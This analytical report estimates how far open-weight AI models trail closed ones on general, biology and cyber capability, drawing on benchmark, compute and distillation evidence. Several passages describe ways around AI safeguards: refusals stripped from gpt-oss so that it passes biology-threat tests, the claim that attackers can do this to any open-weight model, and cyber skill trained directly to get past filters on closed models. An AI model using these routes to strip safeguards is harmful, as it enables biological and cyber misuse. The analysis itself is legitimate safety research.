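GPT-5.5 beat every expert on all four tests, except for one person who had answered only two WCB questions.

The widest set of results for open-weight models is in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). Reflection AI tested its own open-weight model, Beam, and 12 others, including GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model answered every question three times, without tools and at its highest reasoning setting. On one test, apparently HPCT, every model beat the expert reference score. Scores ranged from 48.3% to 61%, and the top five were within one point of each other.

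If that test is HPCT and the two set-ups are comparable, none of these models had reached GPT-5.5's 64.7%. GPT-5.5 went on sale on 23 April 2026, so the lag at that level would be more than six months. This would hold even if Kimi K3.1 Pro, which isn't in Reflection AI's list, matches GPT-5.5, because Moonshot didn't post its weights until 4 November. But the set-ups could easily account for a difference of less than four points, because SecureBio ran at least ten attempts per question and Reflection AI limited the length of each answer. If they do, the best open-weight models may have caught up months earlier.

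### How a ceiling hides a lag

A test can still measure a lag after models outscore the experts. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, expert virologists average 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), so a model that has just passed that score still has a lot of room to improve. But once the best models' scores stop rising, they no longer show which model is better.

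In this example with invented numbers, the answer key for one test is wrong on a tenth of the questions, so even a perfect model scores 90%. The same models also take a harder test without this limit.

| Model | Release date | Test with a 90% ceiling | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed A | January | 80% | 20% |
| Closed B | April | 90% | 35% |
| Closed C | September | 90% | 50% |
| Closed D | January, a year after A | 90% | 65% |
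| Open-weight model | January, a year after A | 90% | 35% |

On the first test, the open-weight model scores the same as the newest closed one and seems to have no lag. On the harder test, it has only just matched Closed B, which is nine months older, and is 30 points behind Closed D.

The match-date method counts back to the first closed model that scored 90%. Here it gives the correct lag of nine months, but only by luck. If the open-weight model were as good as Closed C, its true lag would be four months, and the method would still give nine. Epoch's 5% rule would give zero in both cases, because no closed model is significantly better on this test. An analyst can conclude from the first test only that the lag is between zero and nine months.

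A ceiling causes trouble even before models reach it. With a ceiling of 90%, the ECI formula becomes:

expected score = 0.9 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d)))

With a slope of 0.2, a model 15 ECI points above the test's difficulty should score 86%, and a model 25 points above it should score 89%. That ten-point gap in ECI represents more than eight months of progress at the recent rate, but it changes the score by less than four points. On a test of 100 questions, the standard error of each score would be about three points, so one attempt per question could hardly distinguish the two models.

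GPQA-Diamond, which includes biology and chemistry questions, can miss a large difference between models. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91.4% on it and Claude Mythos Preview at 92.9%, each with an error of about two points, but Mythos Preview scored almost twice as high as GLM-5.2 on PortBench.

Scores on SecureBio's tests are far below 90%, but progress on some of the tests has slowed. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* reports that the best score on the text-only part of VCT rose more than fourfold in about three years. On the full test, *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports a score of 43.8% for o3, and GPT-5.5 reached 52.0% a year later. At that rate, about 0.7 points a month, even a three-point difference on VCT represents more than four months of progress.

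GPT-5.5 scored lower on WCB than GPT-5.2 (53.2% versus 56.2%), although it is a much stronger model in general. The test has also changed. It had 70 questions when OpenAI used it in 2025 and 96 in SecureBio's 2026 evaluation, so scores from the two years don't belong on one trend line.

Some biology tests also overstate models' skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that models can solve some tests based on genetic sequences using only simple statistical patterns. Tuning models to the test is less of a worry with MBCT, HPCT and WCB, which SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists as non-public.

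### Refusals can reverse the order of models

Biology scores depend heavily on how testers treat refusals. GPT-5.4 refused 35% of HPCT questions, and Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90%. If GPT-5.4 got 66% of the remaining questions right and SecureBio marked its refusals as wrong, its score would be 43%. That is lower than the weakest open-weight model's score in Reflection AI's results, so the lag would seem to have vanished.

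SecureBio often corrects for refusals by scoring only the questions a model answers, but this is imperfect because the refused questions may be harder than the rest. That could explain part of the fall in WCB scores, since GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each refused about 16% of the test and GPT-5.5 refused 5%.

Refusals also affect SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, some newer models score below older ones from the same family because their developers added safeguards. Developers can also change safeguards after release. While SecureBio was preparing BioTIER, which measures refusals of dangerous biology questions, Google added filters that raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals by almost 30%. If scores include refusals, the measured lag could therefore shrink when a closed developer tightens its filters, even if no open-weight model improves.

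Refusals can make an open-weight model look less capable than it is. The released gpt-oss scored zero on the test of long written answers about biological threats because it refused every question. After OpenAI removed the refusals, the model beat the expert baseline of about 20%. Since an attacker can remove refusals from any open-weight model, the fair comparison is between versions of open and closed models that don't refuse.

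### Thresholds declared as a precaution

Forecasts often start from the day a closed developer says a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology means that a model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for users, as High as a precaution. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

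The date of such a decision shows when a company could no longer be confident that its model was safe. The capability itself may have appeared earlier, later or not at all. Better tests may not settle whether or when it appeared, because SecureBio expects dangerous biological skill to grow gradually, without a clear line between safe and unsafe models. In February 2026 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Zhang quotes Anthropic's warning that clear answers about the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible".

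The matching date for open-weight models is even harder to find, since their developers often declare nothing. Reflection AI did rate Beam's biological and chemical risk, as "Limited", which it defines as not materially expanding the threats compared with similar open-weight models. A developer could give every new release that rating even as those models as a group became dangerous.

Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases could reach High or beyond without any single large step. If six releases in a row each raised the open-weight record on VCT by two points, each developer could truthfully describe its contribution as small, but the total gain would be 12 points, more than closed models gained in the year after o3.

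### Three ways to estimate the lag anyway

One way to measure the lag is to collect the closed model's scores on the tests behind the developer's decision, run open-weight models on the same tests with the same tools and with refusals removed, and note the first release that equals those scores. The tools matter because browsing can raise biology scores substantially, and ChatGPT agent had a browser. This method works even if the developer was too cautious, because both dates refer to the same level of skill. It fails when scores have reached the tests' ceiling or when the developer won't share the tests or results.

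In OpenAI's own study, gpt-oss was behind o3 on most of the in-house tests even after further training, and OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High. So in August 2025 there was no sign that an open-weight model had reached the level of ChatGPT agent. Running the same tests on the open-weight models released since then would probably show when one did.

Another approach is to use a general index as a proxy. OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks after ChatGPT agent, so GPT-5's ECI of 150 can stand in for the agent's general ability. Kimi K2.6 passed that score about nine months after ChatGPT agent came out. The comparison of gpt-oss and o4-mini supports this approach, because they had similar general ability and similar biology scores. However, GPT-5.5 scored lower on WCB than weaker OpenAI models, which is a reason for caution. SecureBio's index would be a better proxy than ECI if it measured models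 without their refusals.

When neither method gives a firm date, a range is best, and four to ten months is reasonable for biology. The lower end comes from gpt-oss, which was at least 3.6 months behind o3, and from Epoch's general estimate of four months. The upper end comes from the eight-to-ten-month lag the WeirdML team found on private tests in other subjects. The HPCT comparison suggests a lag of more than six months at GPT-5.5's level, so the middle of the range is more likely than the bottom.

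The same range can serve for chemistry, but with much less confidence. OpenAI's threshold covers chemistry and biology together, AISI's chemistry scores don't separate open-weight models from closed ones, and GPQA-Diamond is too easy to reveal a lag. A dated series of chemistry scores for named open-weight models would improve the estimate more than further analysis of existing scores.

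## Whether the lag has narrowed since DeepSeek-R1

Published estimates of the lag on general ability fell from about a year in late 2024 to three months in late 2025, then rose to four months in 2026. Most of the fall comes from a change of method. Measured with one method throughout, the lag shrank sharply in mid-2024, stayed short until the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and has grown somewhat since. For cyber skill, however, AISI's figures suggest a shorter lag in 2026 than in 2025.

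### The estimates in order

In November 2024, TIME reported on an Epoch AI study of hundreds of notable models released since 2018. Epoch compared the models' benchmark results and the computing power used to train them, and concluded that the best open models were about a year behind. Its leading example was Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which came out in July 2024 and matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4's release. TIME suggested that Llama 4 might narrow the gap further, but Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, has the same ECI score as DeepSeek-V3 from December 2024 and trails R1 by almost seven points.

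Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate replaced the one-year figure with the average lag across all ECI scores that both the open and closed frontiers had reached since January 2023. The headline figure was three months, while the method note gives 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

UK AISI's trends report, which covers models up to October 2025, measured the time from each leading closed model's release to the first open model that matched it. The lag was four months on the Artificial Analysis index and eight months on METR's time horizons, though AISI calls the eight-month figure an upper bound. AISI suggests the two lags may differ because open models are tuned to well-known benchmarks or have trouble with long tasks.

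| Period | Source | Method | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| To November 2024 | Epoch AI, reported by TIME | Benchmarks and training compute | About 12 |
| January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI, averaged over scores | 3 to 3.5 |
| To the third quarter of 2025 | UK AISI | Time to match, two outside data sets | 4 and 8 |
| Most of 2025 | AISI, cyber study | Its own cyber tests | 6 to 10 |
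| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI, averaged over days | 4, or 6 by exact scores |
| Spring 2026 | CAISI | Its own suite, US against China | About 8 |
| Mid-2026 | AISI, cyber study | Its own cyber tests | 4 to 7 |

Epoch AI described its May 2026 figure of four months as slightly larger than its October figure of three, but this is weak evidence that the lag has grown because the two were calculated differently. The October calculation averages over scores, so a slow catch-up counts only for the range of scores it covers. The May calculation averages over days, which gives long waits more weight. The October interval also includes four months.

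### Why a year became three months

Llama 3.1-405B explains much of the disagreement between Epoch's 2024 and 2025 estimates. By the scores in Epoch's May 2026 table, it surpassed every closed model released before Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When it came out, GPT-4 had been out for 16.3 months and GPT-4o for 2.3, so an analyst could accurately report either lag, depending on which model was used for comparison.

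The table below uses those May 2026 scores for every closed model that set a new record from GPT-4 to GPT-5 Pro. The wait is the time until an open-weight model scored at least as high.

| Closed model | Released | First open-weight model to reach its score | Wait in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Llama 3.1-405B | 16.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Llama 3.1-405B | 5.2 |
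| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Llama 3.1-405B | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Phi-4 | 5.7 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | 4.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Kimi K2.6 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | Kimi K2.6 | 6.4 |

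Open developers needed more than a year to match GPT-4, an unusually long lag, because it was so far ahead of everything else in 2023. A study published in 2024 gave that episode a lot of weight, while an average over all scores up to October 2025 also includes the much shorter lags that followed.

Epoch AI treats scores as tied when their difference is not statistically significant, which also shortens the later estimate. It counted DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. Using exact scores would put the catch-up two months later, when Llama 3.1-405B came out.

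Comparing training compute can also make the lag look longer, because a developer who trains more efficiently needs less compute to reach the same ability. DeepSeek-V3 used less than a sixth of GPT-4's estimated training compute but scores seven points higher on ECI. TIME noted this limitation in its report on the 2024 study.

The two methods give different lags for 1 November 2024. On ECI, the best open-weight model was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, and the first closed model to score above it had come out 4.4 months earlier. Epoch's 2024 study put the lag at about a year. That was about right for the first half of 2024, when the lag on ECI averaged 13 months, but by ECI it was out of date when TIME reported it.

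### DeepSeek-R1 and the models that followed

R1 is a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had introduced this approach with o1-preview and released the full o1 to API customers on 17 December 2024. In a comparison from just before R1's release, Epoch AI found that o1 led Phi-4 by 20 percentage points on GPQA-Diamond and by 29 on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. Phi-4 was then the best downloadable model on both tests.

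DeepSeek released R1's weights on 20 January 2025, cutting the capability gap on ECI from 9.7 points to 3.0. R1 came out 34 days after o1, the first closed model to score higher.

The following series shows the lag for each open-weight model that set a new record, counted from the first closed model with a higher score. It leaves out GLM-5.1 (eight months behind) because its open-weight status is unconfirmed.

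| Open-weight model | Released | First closed model with a higher score | Lag in months | Capability gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | o1 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | May 2025 | o1 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B (July version) | July 2025 | o3 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | o3 | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | GPT-5 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
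| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 | 6.1 |

After the first row, the lags rise and fall with no clear trend. R1 is a poor starting point because people chose it for being unusually close to the frontier, and almost any series that begins with an exceptionally short lag will appear to widen. A series that begins with Qwen2-72B, which was 14.8 months behind in June 2024, would appear to narrow sharply.

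Averaging over every day of a period keeps the result from depending on release days, and the May 2026 table allows this for both 2025 and 2026. With exact scores, the average lag was 3.4 months from Llama 3.1-405B's release to the end of 2024, 4.9 months in 2025 and 7.0 months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. The average capability gap rose from 5.3 points in 2025 to 8.1 in 2026. The 2026 gap agrees with Epoch's figure of eight points, but the 2026 lag is a month longer than the six months Epoch reports for exact scores. The lag estimates may therefore be slightly too high, though the same calculation produced the figures for both years.

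Open-weight models also took longer to match the scores set by closed ones. They took an average of 4.4 months to match the four closed records set between February and September 2024, and 7.2 months to match the six set between December 2024 and October 2025. Gemini 3 Pro set the next record in November 2025, and no open-weight model in the table had matched it by 28 May 2026, more than six months later.

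On ECI, the lag shrank before R1, and later evidence leans towards a longer lag. This agrees with UK AISI's trends report, which found that the lag narrowed over the year and a half to January 2025, when R1 was released, and that its size afterwards depended on the test.

### Cyber skill and AISI's two ranges

AISI's cyber study comes closest to tracking the lag on a dangerous capability over time. It estimates a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months in 2026. The midpoint fell by 2.5 months, from eight to 5.5, though the ranges overlap between six and seven months.

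The 2026 range depends mainly on two models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Both came out within about ten weeks of Claude Mythos Preview, so April's jump in closed models' capabilities had little time to lengthen the lag. If the best open-weight model in December 2026 still fell short of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, it would be about eight months behind, even if it were much better than GLM-5.2.

Epoch's later estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 could mean that the lag has already started to widen. But Epoch used different tests from AISI, so the rise from AISI's four months doesn't establish a trend. The fall from AISI's eight months on METR's time horizons in 2025 to Mozilla's 4.4 months in 2026 doesn't establish one either, because AISI matched individual models and treated its figure as an upper bound, while Mozilla fitted trend lines.

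### CAISI's trend lines

Some readers see a widening lag in CAISI's chart of American and Chinese models, and The Decoder described the gap as growing. CAISI used least squares to fit a straight line to each country's frontier. The chart draws on 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

CAISI says that the American frontier "tends to lead" the Chinese one by roughly eight months, which describes a steady lag. But it doesn't give the slopes of the lines, which would settle whether the lag is steady or growing. If the Chinese line rises at a fraction r of the American rate, the lag grows by 1 − r months every month. At 80% of the American rate, for example, it would grow by 2.4 months a year, and an eight-month lag today would have been 5.6 months a year ago.

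A least-squares line is also sensitive to the last data points. GPT-5.5 came out one day before V4 Pro and scored 261 points above Claude Opus 4.6, which was less than three months old. Adding a model like that at the end of the chart tilts the American line upwards. V4 Pro, also at the end, did worst on the tests that separate models most, which holds down the end of the Chinese line.

The gap in points between the lines can also grow while the lag in months stays the same, because the gap equals the lag multiplied by the frontier's rate of progress. CAISI judged V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, so V4 Pro's score of 800 is a rough estimate of GPT-5's. GPT-5.5 came eight and a half months after GPT-5 and scored 1260, which implies about 54 points a month. At that rate, an eight-month lag equals about 430 points, which gives the frontier model roughly 11 times the odds of solving a task. At half that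 rate, the same lag would give it only about 3.3 times the odds.

CAISI's later figure of six months for GLM-5.2 points towards a shorter lag, but CAISI had changed its benchmarks by then. Neither the chart nor the later figure supports a firm claim about whether the lag has grown or shrunk since R1.

### Fewer months can still mean a larger capability gap

A shorter lag doesn't guarantee that open-weight models are closer to the frontier in ability, because the frontier advances further each month when progress is faster. By the formula used for Lyptus's cyber horizons, the closed frontier's horizon is 2^(L/D) times that of a model L months behind, where D is the frontier's doubling time in months.

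UK AISI has published two estimates of D for cyber tasks. Its trends report gives an upper bound of roughly eight months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for progress since reasoning models appeared in late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The revised figure is for tasks that models complete 80% of the time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

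The table applies both doubling times to AISI's two lag ranges, with the result for the midpoint first and the range in brackets.

| Period | Lag in months | Ratio if D is 8 months | Ratio if D is 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 | 2.0 (1.7 to 2.4) | 3.25 (2.4 to 4.4) |
| 2026 | 4 to 7 | 1.6 (1.4 to 1.8) | 2.25 (1.8 to 2.8) |

Pairing each lag with the doubling time AISI was quoting at the time implies that a closed model could do tasks 2.0 times as long as the best open-weight model could in 2025, and 2.25 times as long in 2026. On this reading, the capability gap grew slightly while the lag fell by about a third.

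That comparison is probably wrong for cyber, because AISI's estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time covers progress since late 2024 and so already applied in 2025. Using it for both years, the ratio fell from 3.25 to 2.25, so open-weight models got closer in ability as well as in time. The gap appeared to widen because AISI revised its doubling-time estimate between the two lag measurements.

Faster progress in 2026 could still reverse this. According to Help Net Security, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 significantly outperformed the trend of doubling every 4.7 months, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. With a lag of 5.5 months, the ratio would return to its 2025 level of 3.25 if the doubling time fell to about 3.2 months. AISI may have trouble measuring such a change because the two models solved nearly all of the longest tasks in its limited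 suite.

Both the lag and the capability gap in general ability appear to have grown. The gap averaged 5.3 ECI points in 2025 and was 8.1 points in early 2026. By Epoch's rough rule that five points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, closed models' time horizons would be about 2.1 times as long as those of open-weight models in 2025, and about 3.1 times as long in early 2026.

### How few models carry the trend

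The ECI evidence for 2025 and early 2026 comes from six record-setting open-weight releases by three companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2.6 account for four of the six most recent lags. Leaving out R1 and the July version of Qwen3-235B would raise the average lag for 2025 from 4.9 months to 6.2 and remove more than half of the difference between the 2025 and 2026 averages.

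Small errors in scores can also change the measured lag. Kimi K2.5 scored 0.09 points above o3-pro, and if it had scored just below, its lag on release would have been 7.6 months instead of 5.7. Epoch's intervals for most of these models are about ten points wide, larger than any of the capability gaps in the release table. The table has no score for DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models of April 2026.

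Missing scores also distorted the measured gap in October 2025, when Epoch AI warned that it probably looked larger than it was. gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2 didn't yet have enough results for a score, and Epoch expected both to beat the May version of R1. In the May 2026 table, gpt-oss-120b scores 1.4 points below that R1 version, and MiniMax-M2 still has no score. But the July version of Qwen3-235B, which also had no score in October, scores 3.6 points above that R1 version. Epoch was right that the gap looked too large, though because of a different model. The 2026 averages could shrink in the same way once evaluators test more open-weight models.

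The lag on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index seems to have narrowed somewhat, from 95 days for Kimi K3 in July 2026 to 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, but this compares only two models from one company.

It is therefore fairly safe to say that open-weight models were much closer to the frontier in 2025 and 2026 than in early 2024, and that their lag on general ability has not shrunk steadily since R1. The lag has plausibly grown by one or two months, but the evidence for this is weak. It has also plausibly narrowed in cyber, though that evidence comes from even fewer models. A forecaster has better grounds for using a recent lag with a wide range around it than for extending a trend in either direction.

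## What sets the length of the lag

Extrapolating from a recent lag assumes that its causes will persist. These include each side's computing power, how quickly open-weight developers learn from closed ones, and which models companies and governments let people download. Some of these causes would keep the lag constant in months, others would keep the capability gap constant in points, and a few could change both within weeks.

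A constant lag in months and a constant gap in points look the same while the closed frontier improves at a steady rate. Epoch's averages were three months and about seven points in October 2025 and four months and eight points in May 2026, which fits either description. The two differ when progress speeds up. At 14 ECI points a year, an eight-point gap equals a lag of 6.9 months. If the closed frontier started rising twice as fast, a constant gap would cut the lag to 3.4 months, and a constant lag would widen the gap to 16 points.

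### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. These are Epoch AI's estimates, in units of 10^24 operations, beside each model's ECI score from the same table.

| Model | Released | ECI | Training compute | Epoch's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (closed) | March 2023 | 126.0 | 21 | Likely |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (closed) | February 2025 | 142.0 | 33 | Likely |
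| DeepSeek-R1, May version (open-weight) | May 2025 | 142.2 | 4.0 | Confident |
| Grok 4 (closed) | July 2025 | 147.4 | 500 | Speculative |
| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 150.0 | 66 | Speculative |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 | Likely |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the May version of R1 are the best pair to compare, because their scores are almost equal and neither compute estimate is speculative. DeepSeek used about an eighth of the compute and released its model three months later. Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 with less than a tenth of the compute, if the guess for GPT-5 is right. It also beat Grok 4, which may have used 86 times as much compute, but Epoch thinks Grok 4 was inefficient for its size. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro still used only about a seventh as much compute as GPT-5.

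The gap between companies' total compute spending is similarly large. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

Part of the reason followers manage with less is ordinary progress. Better methods reduce the compute needed for any given score, and a developer who trains later benefits from them. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, a developer with k times less compute reaches a score this many months after the leader:

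wait = 12 × ln(k) / ln(g)

DeepSeek-V3 gives a rough minimum for g. It beat GPT-4 by seven points on less than a sixth of the compute, 21 months later, so the requirement fell at least 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would wait 27 months. A tenfold yearly fall would still mean waiting 12 months, and a six-month wait would need a hundredfold fall. Open-weight models catch up much faster than ordinary progress can explain, so their developers are probably also learning from the leaders. (Closed developers may also spend compute on abilities that ECI doesn't measure, which would make them look more wasteful than they are.)

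If ability rises with the logarithm of compute, a tenfold compute disadvantage alone produces the same capability gap in points whether the frontier is moving quickly or slowly. Epoch guesses, without much confidence, that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese companies hasn't changed much, and that this is why the capability gap hasn't either.

The compute gap could easily grow over the next few years. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while US export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Closed developers can also run more copies of better models to speed up their research, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays the same. However, Chinese companies can smuggle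 chips or rent them abroad, and China may eventually make enough of its own. Epoch considers it unlikely that the gap will narrow much within two or three years.

### Copying methods

Most of an AI company's compute goes to experiments, many of which lead nowhere. Once a closed developer has shown that an approach works, followers can skip many of the failures. Epoch AI cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of the design came close to reproducing it within seven months. Its version used roughly half the compute and scored 80% on an accuracy measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Several companies likewise released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

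Epoch doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold compute disadvantage. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend more on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying hasn't replaced their own research. Closed developers can copy open-weight ones more easily than the reverse, because open-weight developers publish more. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day it came out would need time to train a model, perhaps three months in Epoch's example.

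Training time is a reason to expect a constant lag in months, because working out a method and running it takes a certain amount of time however large the advance is. The lag can be shorter when a follower already has a suitable base model and needs only to train it further. Z.ai was able to release GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2 this way.

New kinds of training break the pattern. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each era, a closed developer takes the lead with a new approach, and other developers then reproduce it. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, which opened the reasoning era. In the agent era, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match GPT-5.2.

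Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. Three eras are too few to establish that, and the second halving depends on starting the clock at Opus 4.5. If the clock starts at GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their own tests, the catch-up time falls only from 8.5 months to six. They chose the benchmarks partly by taste, and they still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work although Kimi K3 may score higher on their composite. The cycle is more plausible than the halving, so a forecaster can expect a long lag just after a closed developer introduces a new kind of training and a shorter one a year later.

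### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A trailing developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which passes on some of the stronger model's skill for a fraction of the cost of developing it.

Published experiments show that this works, at least for narrow skills. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and Epoch AI compiled the results:

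| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5 trained on R1 | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5 trained on R1 | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5 trained on R1 | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled model keeps most of R1's score on MATH but less than half of it on GPQA. Small models seem to have trouble absorbing broad knowledge, so gains on a single benchmark exaggerate how much distillation helps. Epoch roughly estimates that distillation lets a developer keep most of a model's general ability with several times less compute, though not ten times less.

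Much less is certain about what particular companies have done. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. It alleges that MiniMax made at least ten million exchanges with Claude, which Epoch converts to about 100 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 tokens each. DeepSeek used four billion tokens to pass R1's skills to smaller models, so MiniMax's amount is large enough to matter if the allegation is true. Some analysts also compare models' favourite words and phrases to infer which model learned from which. This evidence is weak, and people have used similar reasoning to suggest that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

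The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to improve Kimi K3. It argues that distillation could explain why K3 does well on general benchmarks but poorly at writing exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a data set of Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming but very few exploits. The governments' institutes switched such filters off when they tested American models, so they measured a skill that ordinary customers can't get from the models' answers.

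This explanation is reasonable, but there are at least two reasons to doubt that it is the main one. First, K3 also did much worse on FrontierMath than on agent tasks, and no safety filter stops anyone from collecting mathematics answers. K3 may simply be weak on hard problems that Moonshot hadn't prepared it for. Second, Fable 5 had been out for only about five weeks when Moonshot launched K3, which left time for some late training but not much more. Moonshot may still have distilled Claude, possibly using earlier versions.

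GLM-5.3 shows that a developer can get past the filters on closed models by training for the skill directly. Z.ai let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios, and its ExploitBench score more than doubled on the same base model. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* page describes the cyber skill as "emergent" and says it grew faster than expected, which is somewhat hard to reconcile with deliberate practice. Either way, the filters slow the spread of exploit skill only until an open-weight developer decides to work on it. Nathan Lambert, a researcher Epoch cites, similarly argues that reasoning in general takes large-scale practice by trial and error as well as another model's answers.

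Distillation is therefore a reason to expect a roughly constant lag in general ability, because followers can begin collecting a model's answers as soon as it goes on sale. For exploit skill, distillation suggests a longer lag, followed by a sudden catch-up when someone builds the practice environments. Distillation cannot take a follower past the model it learns from, so it gives no reason to expect the lag to reach zero.

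### Closed models that stay restricted

Developers have always held models for a while before release. Cloutier and colleagues put the delay at 218 days for GPT-4. They assume that Claude Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the release of Fable 5. If an open-weight model matched Fable 5 four months after that release, the published lag would be four months, but on that assumption the match would come almost eight months after the skill first existed.

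Access to AI models has tightened as their cyber skills have grown. According to The News' *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*, the US government limited foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos model and asked OpenAI to preview GPT-5.6 to selected partners first. OpenAI and Anthropic both make organisations register before using the models that are best at exploiting vulnerabilities, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

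These restrictions leave followers fewer answers to train on, which should lengthen the true lag, though the lag can look shorter if it is measured from the date the model goes on general sale. The restrictions probably slow distillation more than independent work, because competitors still know the skill is attainable.

Detecting distillation is harder than restricting a model. In March 2026 Anthropic added code to Claude Code, its programming tool, to detect whether a user was in China or linked to a Chinese AI laboratory. After a developer found the code, Alibaba banned its employees from using the tool, and Anthropic said it would remove the code.

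When a closed developer withholds its best model for longer, the lag changes abruptly, but the usual data won't show the change until the model goes on sale. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the cyber trend, which gives an idea of how large the change can be. If open-weight models stay on their old trend, they will take up to seven months longer to match Mythos Preview than their past lag suggests.

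### Open-weight developers that keep their weights

The open-weight frontier depends on a few companies choosing to release the weights of their best models, and those choices change. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay in July 2024 arguing for open models. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark only through an API, with a plan to offer open versions eventually. Baidu moved from closed to open models with ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek's success as a reason.

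Meta's decision not to release Muse Spark's weights kept the lag much longer. Muse Spark scores 155.1 in Epoch AI's May 2026 table, and the first closed models to beat that score, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, came out 62 days before it. If Meta had released the weights on 8 April, the lag on ECI would have fallen immediately from eight months to two.

Alibaba's decisions have affected the lag much less so far. According to Epoch AI, Alibaba has released the weights of most of its models since mid-2024 but kept its best ones closed. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* says that Alibaba first kept its top model proprietary shortly before April 2026. Epoch's date looks right, because Alibaba had already released Qwen3-Max only through an API in September 2025. Alibaba apparently kept its best models closed for commercial reasons, and other laboratories kept releasing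 open-weight models. Qwen3-Max scored slightly below an open-weight Qwen model from July 2025, and Qwen 3.6 Plus led the best open-weight model by less than a point for one week.

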